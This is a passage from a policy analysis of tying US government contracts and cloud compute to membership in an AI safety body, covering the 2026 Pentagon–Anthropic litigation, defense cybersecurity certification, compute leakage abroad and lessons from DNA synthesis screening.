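Requiring membership in a full safety body is harder to defend on those grounds. The body would examine models that the government never buys, including models a developer uses only internally, and its main purpose would be to protect the public from catastrophe. The government could answer that a reckless developer is an unreliable supplier, or that a catastrophe would be extremely expensive for the Treasury. Judges who follow *Kahn* might accept those arguments, but judges who follow the Kentucky decision would probably see the requirement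 as a safety law for the AI industry that Congress had not passed.

Other statutes would limit the clause, as labor law limited Clinton's order. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires full and open competition for most federal purchases, so an agency would need to justify excluding a capable bidder. The exclusion would be easier to justify if the safety body had to admit every qualified developer, as the 1938 law on securities brokers required of the brokers' association. The safety body would also invite a free speech objection if it used compulsory membership fees to lobby Congress. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make lawyers pay for the regulation of their profession but not for political causes.

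If Congress itself wrote the purchasing condition, the argument about the 1949 Act would no longer apply, but the constitutional limits on private power and compelled speech still would.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what happens when a frontier developer refuses a contract term. The government was trying to remove safety restrictions, the reverse of what a membership condition would do, but it used the same threat of lost business.

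Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

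On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or else use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

The government responded with three measures of very different breadth:

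- On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out.
- About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems directly or through other contractors.

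The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, complied the same day by suspending Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week, and the Pentagon told its offices to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws that Congress assigned to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a 2010 law aimed at covert sabotage by adversaries beyond its scope. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with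 Anthropic.

Lin accepted in her ruling that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes and may end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to tell all agencies to stop using a company's products, because Anthropic had not clearly shown this. An order that gave a neutral reason, applied to every developer and allowed time to respond would therefore be much harder to challenge in court than the one Trump posted.

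The government won in the other court, the D.C. Circuit, where a panel voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good motives are no defense, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required intentional and deceptive subversion. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between the secretary's terms and a national security label.

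On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and its commercial business with defense contractors.

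If the panel's decision stands, the Pentagon will have a stronger tool than the 1949 Act for punishing developers that refuse its terms, but that tool would not fit a membership condition very well. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to shape how each new version of Claude behaves, together with the limits the company insisted on. Staying out of a safety body is not in itself a way of manipulating a product, so the Pentagon would need another reason to call a non-member a supply chain risk.

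### What exclusion costs a developer

Direct federal sales are a small part of the leading developers' income. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If the Pentagon had spent all of it evenly, it would have paid $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic announced in February 2026. OpenAI's June 2025 award had the same ceiling but ran for roughly one year, so it was worth at most about 1% of the $20 billion annual rate that OpenAI's revenue had passed by the end of 2025. Google's award also had a $200 million ceiling, which, even if spent in a single year, would be about 0.05% of the more than $400 billion its parent company took in during 2025.

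These percentages leave out other federal sales, such as Google's cloud services, and are based on contract ceilings rather than actual payments. Some of the largest deals were designed to bring in almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to civilian agencies for $1. The developers presumably wanted to establish themselves in the government and win larger contracts later.

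In the invented example, membership in the safety body costs a developer $283 million. If the developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of federal sales, joining is worthwhile only if staying out would lose it more than about $1.4 billion in sales. If it keeps 50 cents, the threshold falls to $566 million. A contract worth $100 million a year is far below either amount.

A developer can lose much more if a contract includes a flow-down clause, which requires a government contractor to pass a term on to its own suppliers. Such a clause can affect even a developer that has never signed a federal contract. If a defense company uses Claude to write software for the Pentagon and the Pentagon forbids it, Anthropic loses a private-sector customer. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients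 by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. At a 20% margin, losing $2 billion in sales would reduce profit by $400 million, enough to make the developer in the example join.

Much of that estimate depended on fear and on the breadth of Hegseth's announcement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though the defense designation did not cover that work. In May the design software company Figma told investors that the dispute might harm its federal sales because the AI features it sells to agencies run on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

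The lawful version of the flow-down was narrower. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. The 2010 law did not even stop them from using Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under a membership clause with the same limits, a company outside the body would lose its share of government work and some cautious customers, but not all its business with military contractors.

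Lin's injunction then prevented most of the damage, so Anthropic's losses only partly show what a full exclusion would do. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts, Lin attributed this to the injunction. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

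Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term while facing that loss. It is one company, and it said that accepting the term would contradict the purpose it was founded for, so its refusal does not mean that a developer would take the same loss to avoid safety tests. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that the threat of exclusion will get a developer to sign within days.

The government also had trouble giving up the product. On March 4, a day after the designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed its chief executive that the two sides were very close to a deal. By April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. If the developer of the best available model is not a member, an agency that wants the model will look for an exception, and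 a membership clause with many exceptions would soon lose its force.

### Suppliers that do not control the model

The GSA ran into the practical problems of flow-down while writing a general contract clause for AI in 2026. Its first draft, in March, would have required sellers to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose. After industry complained, the GSA published a revised version as a proposed rule on June 17. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported that contractors thought the revision was better but still wanted changes. The comment period closed on August 3.

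The more than 75 comments included objections from some of the largest technology companies, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Many of them concerned cases where the company that signs the government contract did not make the model. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, objected to taking responsibility for models it does not control. It asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue it government-wide and that the rule's terms conflicted with normal commercial practice.

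Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude open models from federal work. A developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no contact with the agency that eventually uses it, or even know that the agency is using it. The developer has signed nothing and receives no government data, so it cannot accept duties about handling that data. A contractor required to pass those duties on to the developer would therefore have to stop using the model.

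The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members could not guarantee that someone else's model is politically neutral, stop its developer from having people review content, or reveal as much of the model's intermediate reasoning as the clause demands. Some companies warned that they might sell to agencies through channels other than the GSA.

A membership clause would avoid part of this trouble. Palantir can check whether a developer is on a register, even though it can't promise how the developer's model will behave. The contractor's duty would be clear and take little work, so a membership requirement would be easier to pass down a supply chain than the GSA's terms.

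The threat of losing federal use would still put little pressure on developers of open-weight models to join, because a developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from that use. Thomas would have the supervising agency keep a registry of cleared open models, tested at public expense, and require anyone who deploys one to attest that they have not weakened its safeguards. A purchasing clause could accept a model's place on that registry instead of membership, but this would require a second system of approval.

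Palantir's complaint about commercial practice also has some legal support. Since 1994, federal law has encouraged agencies to buy commercial products on terms close to those private customers accept. Developers sell most of their models as commercial products, and no private customer now asks whether the developer belongs to a safety body. Without a statute, the administration would need to explain why the government should be the first customer to ask.

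### Private assessors in defense contracts

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest working precedent for contracts that depend on private examiners. Defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements since the end of 2017. At first they mostly assessed their own compliance, and a 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. The Pentagon decided to require many of them to get certified by an outside assessor before they could win a contract.

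CMMC has three levels. Companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves every year. Those with more sensitive information assess themselves or hire a private assessor every three years, depending on the contract. For the most sensitive programs, government staff do a further assessment. A nonprofit, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessor firms, and Pentagon staff check the firms' own security. An assessor may not certify a company it has recently advised. Contractors must ensure that subcontractors handling the same kind of information hold the right certificate.

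The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 rule that an outside certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over the three-year cycle and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures exclude the cost of meeting the security requirements, which already applied to the companies. Such a sum would be very small for a frontier developer, though examining its models would cost far more than inspecting its computer network.

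Assessors have been in shorter supply than money. The Pentagon expected nearly 77,000 companies to need an outside certificate eventually, but in the fall of 2025 only about 80 firms had authority to issue them. At full scale, that would mean more than 25,000 certifications a year, or over 300 for each firm. A safety body with perhaps a dozen members would not face such a long queue, but it would have difficulty finding people who can judge a frontier model and don't already work for one of the companies being examined.

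The program also took much longer than its planners intended. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020 and began a limited introduction that November. It redesigned the program a year later, after small businesses complained about the cost, and started putting the new clause into contracts only on November 10, 2025. The 2025 rule generally requires outside certification for the relevant contracts from November 10, 2026, and extends the clause to all applicable contracts two years after that. The security requirements already existed when the program began, whereas a safety body would still have to write its standards.

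Enforcement so far has come mainly through the False Claims Act, in cases about the older self-assessments. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. Its consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It settled the case in March 2025 for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. In May 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle another cybersecurity case. For a developer with billions in revenue, penalties of this size would matter less than a ban on further contracts.

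CMMC has a stronger legal basis than a membership clause would. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to create a cybersecurity framework for its contractors, and the certificate covers only the systems that handle the government's information. The equivalent for AI would be an outside certificate for each model that an agency buys, which would not cover the training runs and internal models that a safety body would most want to examine.

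## Training that moves to suppliers outside the condition

A developer that American suppliers refuse to serve can take its order to a supplier that does not apply the condition. Climate economists call a similar problem leakage, when factories move to countries without a carbon price. For compute, the leakage rate is

compute moved to uncovered suppliers / all compute displaced from covered suppliers

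As an invented example, suppose non-members are buying 100 units of compute a year from American suppliers when the condition takes effect. The buyers of 70 units join the safety body and keep buying. Buyers of another 20 units move to foreign suppliers, and the last 10 units are no longer bought because their buyers give up or train smaller models. Of the 30 units no longer bought from American suppliers, 20 have moved abroad, so the leakage rate is 67%, although only 20% of the original 100 units have moved.

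Either figure can mislead without the other. The condition does little harm to developers that refuse to join, since 67% of their training continues, and 20% of training now happens at suppliers that don't ask about membership.

| Invented case | Joins | Moves | Goes unused | Leakage rate | Share of original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most buyers join | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 20% |
| Nearly all join | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
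| Few join and few can move | 10 | 20 | 70 | 22% | 20% |

A leakage rate of 100% means that only 2% of the compute has left when nearly all buyers join, although the rate alone can suggest complete failure. The rate is low when few buyers join and few can move, but the condition has then stopped 70% of the training, some of it presumably harmless, and as much training remains outside it as in the original case.

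Both figures also leave out how the displaced compute is divided. The same 20 units may be enough to train a frontier model if one developer holds them all, but not if they are split among 20 developers. At the speeds assumed earlier, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An outside supplier therefore matters mainly if it can provide compute on that scale to a single customer at a price the customer can afford.

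Most of the evidence on how developers get compute from other suppliers comes from China, because American export controls have kept Chinese developers from buying the best Nvidia chips since 2022. The evidence shows roughly how much compute they obtained in other ways, but it can't be used to calculate a leakage rate because nobody knows how much they would have bought without the controls.

### Clouds in other countries

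The easiest alternative is to rent the same Nvidia chips in a country without the rule. A training run does not have to be near the model's users, so a developer in California loses little by renting machines in Malaysia. Chinese companies already rent abroad. American export controls generally allowed this when Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* appeared in April 2026, with restrictions on certain uses and on blacklisted firms. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have produced. Most of the compute available to China comes from domestic companies and machines rented remotely.

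A single foreign cloud provider can have enough chips to train a frontier model. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

Renting abroad probably costs little extra, since the chips are the same. In the earlier invented example, a developer preferred to stay out of the safety body if an outside supplier could provide compute immediately for a surcharge below 14%. A foreign cloud with spare machines might well offer those terms, but the developer may find it harder to locate 29,000 spare chips than to pay for them.

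The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access does not cover American developers that rent computing power abroad. To cover them, the department would have to add a membership requirement to its export licenses.

Alternatively, other governments could adopt the condition. Heim and colleagues thought their cloud oversight scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with looser rules. They also warned that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. A government whose cloud companies were gaining the displaced business would have a further reason not to adopt the condition.

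### Chinese-made chips

If export licenses closed foreign clouds to non-members, a developer could look for chips made in China, where Huawei is the leading designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations put the figure at 4% for 2026, using assumptions meant to favor Huawei, and expected it to fall to 2% in 2027.

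Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor. It has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The chips are also expensive for what they do. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 gives a buyer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming prices of $40,000 and $20,000. If chips make up half the cost of compute and other costs stay the same, switching to Huawei would raise a developer's compute bill by 120%. The two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more for running a model than for training one, so Chinese chips are a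 better substitute for running models.

Software is a further problem. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. China's largest data centers are also smaller than America's. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

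An American developer would have to compete for the small supply of Chinese chips with Chinese firms that have few other options. Those chips will therefore mostly serve developers that would not have joined an American safety body anyway. The condition would not cover these developers' training, but that training would count as leakage only if the condition had displaced it from a covered supplier.

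### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, 3% of the world's, and roughly what xAI had at the time. The estimated annual flow tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of the diverted compute is detected. This method gave 530,000. It then estimated the number of dealers in China's gray market and how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. The two results support each other, but less than fully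 independent estimates would, because both rely on some of the same news reports.

Customs records show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Buyers of smuggled chips can pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup that may be enough to cover the fines. In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). The largest, $252 million against Applied Materials, was twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had illegally shipped. If a chip smuggler faced the same ratio and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be half the value of the chips. A 50% markup would cover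 that, though the smuggler may also go to prison.

Smuggled chips are usually too scattered for a frontier training run. One dealer said his customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A Chinese appliance company's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. A developer would need a dozen orders of that size, delivered to the same place, to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

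An American non-member could look for a member willing to resell chips, which would not have to cross a border as a Chinese buyer's do. But it would be breaking the law in a country where prosecutors could seize its assets, whereas selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. It would also have to conceal a data center that draws tens of megawatts. Smuggling seems a realistic option for foreign developers but a poor one for a large American company.

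### Training over many small sites

A developer might also link many small data centers over the internet instead of using a large one. Chips in a training run normally exchange updates after every batch of data. Doing this over home connections would take about 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

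Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with much less communication between them. In a method called DiLoCo, each site independently trains a full copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the shared result. This cuts traffic between sites by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in quality. Compressing the updates reduces traffic further.

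Training loses more efficiency as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralized one.

In December 2025 the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. A network backed by as much money as Bitcoin's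 machines, about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷.

The company Macrocosmos has since trained a model with 100 billion parameters this way. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains that each participant held only part of the model, so nobody needed a machine big enough for all of it. The run used 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centers and reached about 65% of the speed of centralized training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The run was further from the frontier than the model's size suggests, because those 48 chips have the combined speed of about 15 H100s.

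The same techniques are more useful to a developer with a few medium-sized data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centers that needs less bandwidth and tolerates hardware failures better. A non-member could use a similar method to combine machines from several foreign clouds, even if none of them had 29,000 chips to spare. Based on the figures above, training across eight sites would take 50% more compute. In the invented example, joining would cost the developer less than that extra compute. Splitting a run among American clouds instead would leave records that the supervising agency could add up.

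The table compares how long various amounts of compute would take to perform 10²⁶ operations. One of the largest American data centers could do it in about four days.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, each taken as one H100 | 86,000 | 34 days |
| A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output | 88,000 | 33 days, at Nvidia's efficiency |
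| One large smuggled order | 2,400 | 3.3 years |
| Largest active internet training network, December 2025 | 2,250 | 3.5 years |
| The chips that trained Orion-100B | 15 | Over 500 years |

Foreign clouds are the only outlet that an American developer could use soon, at full scale and at a modest extra cost.

### Models trained outside and run inside

Leakage does more damage when the developer releases its model's weights. The condition applies when a developer obtains compute for training, so if the developer trains elsewhere and then releases the weights, anybody in the United States can download and run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, which 13 H100s provide. A cloud provider looking for frontier training runs would not notice a rental that small.

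Downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the lag for cybersecurity skills alone at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

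The Chinese developers among them have achieved this with much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may be part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer short of compute can evidently stay within months of the frontier. Driving a non-member to worse suppliers might therefore delay its models by less than the difference in compute suggests.

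These lags also limit how long the safety body's rules can hold back a dangerous capability. Suppose the body requires its members to block help with a certain kind of cyberattack. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, anyone can use it without the block. The rule would still have allowed six months to repair the vulnerable software.

### The hosting rule and the register

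Thomas's proposed ban on uncertified foreign models would apply to cloud hosts, firms that resell access to the models, and companies that build products on them.

Open models would go through the supervising agency's register instead, because their developers have no reason to apply for a certificate. The American companies that deploy them would be responsible for compliance and could use only registered models, but the register would spare each company from repeating the same tests. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a second test.

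For a closed model, the hosting rule removes much of the reward for training elsewhere. In the invented example, each month of delay cost the developer $133 million in sales. If half of those sales were in the United States, being excluded from American hosts for a year would cost it about $800 million, while membership would cost $283 million. Thomas wrote the rule for foreign models because his statute would already require American developers to join. A government that relied on suppliers instead of a legal requirement to join would have to extend the rule to American non-members that trained abroad.

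The ban would be much less effective against individuals. Thomas concedes that even sophisticated blocking will not stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model. He expects regulation to cover businesses better than private users, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That seems right for accidents, fraud and faulty products, but is less convincing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where one determined user may be the main danger and would not care about the register.

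Thomas sees these as near-term measures. In the long run he favors Google's suggestion that each country test its own developers' models and recognize other countries' approvals. That would also reduce leakage, because a developer that moved abroad would face similar tests there. The arrangement depends on governments trusting each other's testing, and China's participation would matter most because the leading open models are Chinese.

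### What happened with synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Some suppliers check both the sequence and the customer before they ship, because someone could use the DNA to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Governments and suppliers have spent almost two decades trying to make these checks universal, but for most of that time a buyer could go to a company that did not check.

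In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts. Members agreed to screen every order against databases of known pathogens, have an expert review any match, check their customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. Members now hold an estimated 80% of the world market, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

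The leakage rate could be close to 100% among buyers who want to avoid screening, even if it is only 20% across all orders. There are about 200 gene synthesis companies in the world, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), and a malicious buyer needs only one that doesn't screen orders.

A 2025 study of suppliers suggested that many shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other researchers disputed its methods, but the Institute for Progress reports that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, confirmed the general finding. The institute's staff also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. These results don't give a reliable rate of inadequate screening for the whole market, but they show that a voluntary consortium with most of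 the business can still leave buyers easy alternatives.

One study put the cost of checking a customer at only $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Even so, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) observed that voluntary screening favors companies that avoid the expense, many of them outside the United States. A cloud provider that turned away a frontier developer would lose far more than the cost of a check.

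The federal government has tried to close the gap with its research money. In April 2024 the White House required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after his deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027.

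The new policy is much stricter, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Suppliers must be certified, verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening tools. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

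The policy does not cover private buyers, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would require all suppliers to screen. NIST's work depends on available funds, and in mid-November the consortium had not yet determined how to fit the policy into its own protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

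The Institute for Progress thinks a screening system can still be useful if one supplier is lax. It modeled a malicious buyer who must decide whether to order, choose a supplier and perhaps try again after a refusal. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference. Protection improved rapidly above 50% or 60%, and at 70% to 80% it was substantial. Partial screening can deter buyers because they risk an investigation with every order if they can't tell which companies screen. The institute therefore advises against publishing a list of companies that do.

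A membership condition for AI would not produce that uncertainty. A developer looking for compute could openly ask a foreign cloud whether it serves non-members, and would risk a refusal rather than a police inquiry. Partial coverage should therefore deter developers less than it deters people seeking dangerous DNA. But a frontier run requires tens of thousands of chips, and far fewer than 200 companies can supply those, so covering a few more clouds could make a real difference.

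The research funding rule has already led at least one supplier abroad to improve its screening. The Institute for Progress spoke with a German company that adopted a better tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) likewise expects American market rules to spread screening through economic incentives rather than diplomacy.

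The rule has this effect because it restricts buyers as well as suppliers. An AI safety body could copy it by requiring its members to rent only from clouds that apply the condition. In the invented case at the start of this section, a foreign cloud that accepted the 20 displaced units could then not serve the developers that buy the other 70. A large provider would probably turn down the 20 units, but a small one that did not expect to win members' business would lose nothing by taking them, just as a DNA supplier with only private customers loses nothing under the federal rule.

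## Who gains the power to refuse service

Each supplier that requires membership leaves an excluded developer with one fewer place to buy computing power. If foreign cloud providers required it too, expulsion from the safety body could end a developer's business about as completely as a FINRA bar ends a broker's. The body, the suppliers and the supervising agency would share this power, and each has interests that could distort its decisions.

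The safety body would admit and expel members and write most of the rules they must follow. Suppliers would decide whether a customer is a front for an expelled developer, whether a rental counts as frontier training, and how fast to switch off the machines. In Thomas's July plan, the supervising agency would decide which firms have to join, approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and punish the body if it failed to enforce its rules.

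The agency may not be neutral, because it would answer to the president. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas no longer counts formal independence as a reason to prefer one agency over another. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. Anthropic might well doubt, then, that a decision to expel it was only about safety.

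### What the suppliers own

Google would have more roles than any other company. It proposed the FARO, trains the Gemini models, rents out machines, sells its own chips, and owns part of Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor. As a member of the safety body, Google would help elect the industry's governors. As a supplier, it would have to cut off any developer the body expelled. The other large suppliers have similar conflicts of interest.

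| Company | What it supplies | Its own models | Investments in other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud services, TPU chips | Gemini | About 14% of Anthropic, according to court papers that became public in March 2025 |
| Amazon | Cloud services, Trainium chips | Nova, Ergo | $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024; up to $50 billion in OpenAI, announced in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | MAI | About 27% of OpenAI as of October 2025; up to $5 billion in Anthropic, announced that November |
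| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Up to $10 billion in Anthropic, announced in November 2025; $30 billion in OpenAI, announced in February 2026 |

Later funding rounds have probably changed these stakes, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that a condition on cloud rentals would affect most, have their main suppliers as shareholders. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, has also publicly backed the FINRA model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a week, according to Kahn.

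In the earlier invented example, a supplier gave up $500 million in profit by refusing an outsider's $2.5 billion order. Suppose the outsider's lost business goes to a rival developer. A supplier that owned 14% of the rival would recover its loss only if the rival's value rose by about $3.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion if it owned 27%. But a supplier whose own models won the business would keep the whole gain, so refusing would be profitable once that gain passed $500 million. Google, as a direct competitor, therefore has a stronger motive to exclude a developer than Microsoft gets from its shares in OpenAI.

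Owning shares in a developer also makes a supplier reluctant to refuse it service. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, it would lose the rental income and bear more than a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value. Microsoft would have a strong incentive to interpret the rules leniently, for instance by accepting that an expelled developer's new subsidiary was independent of the developer.

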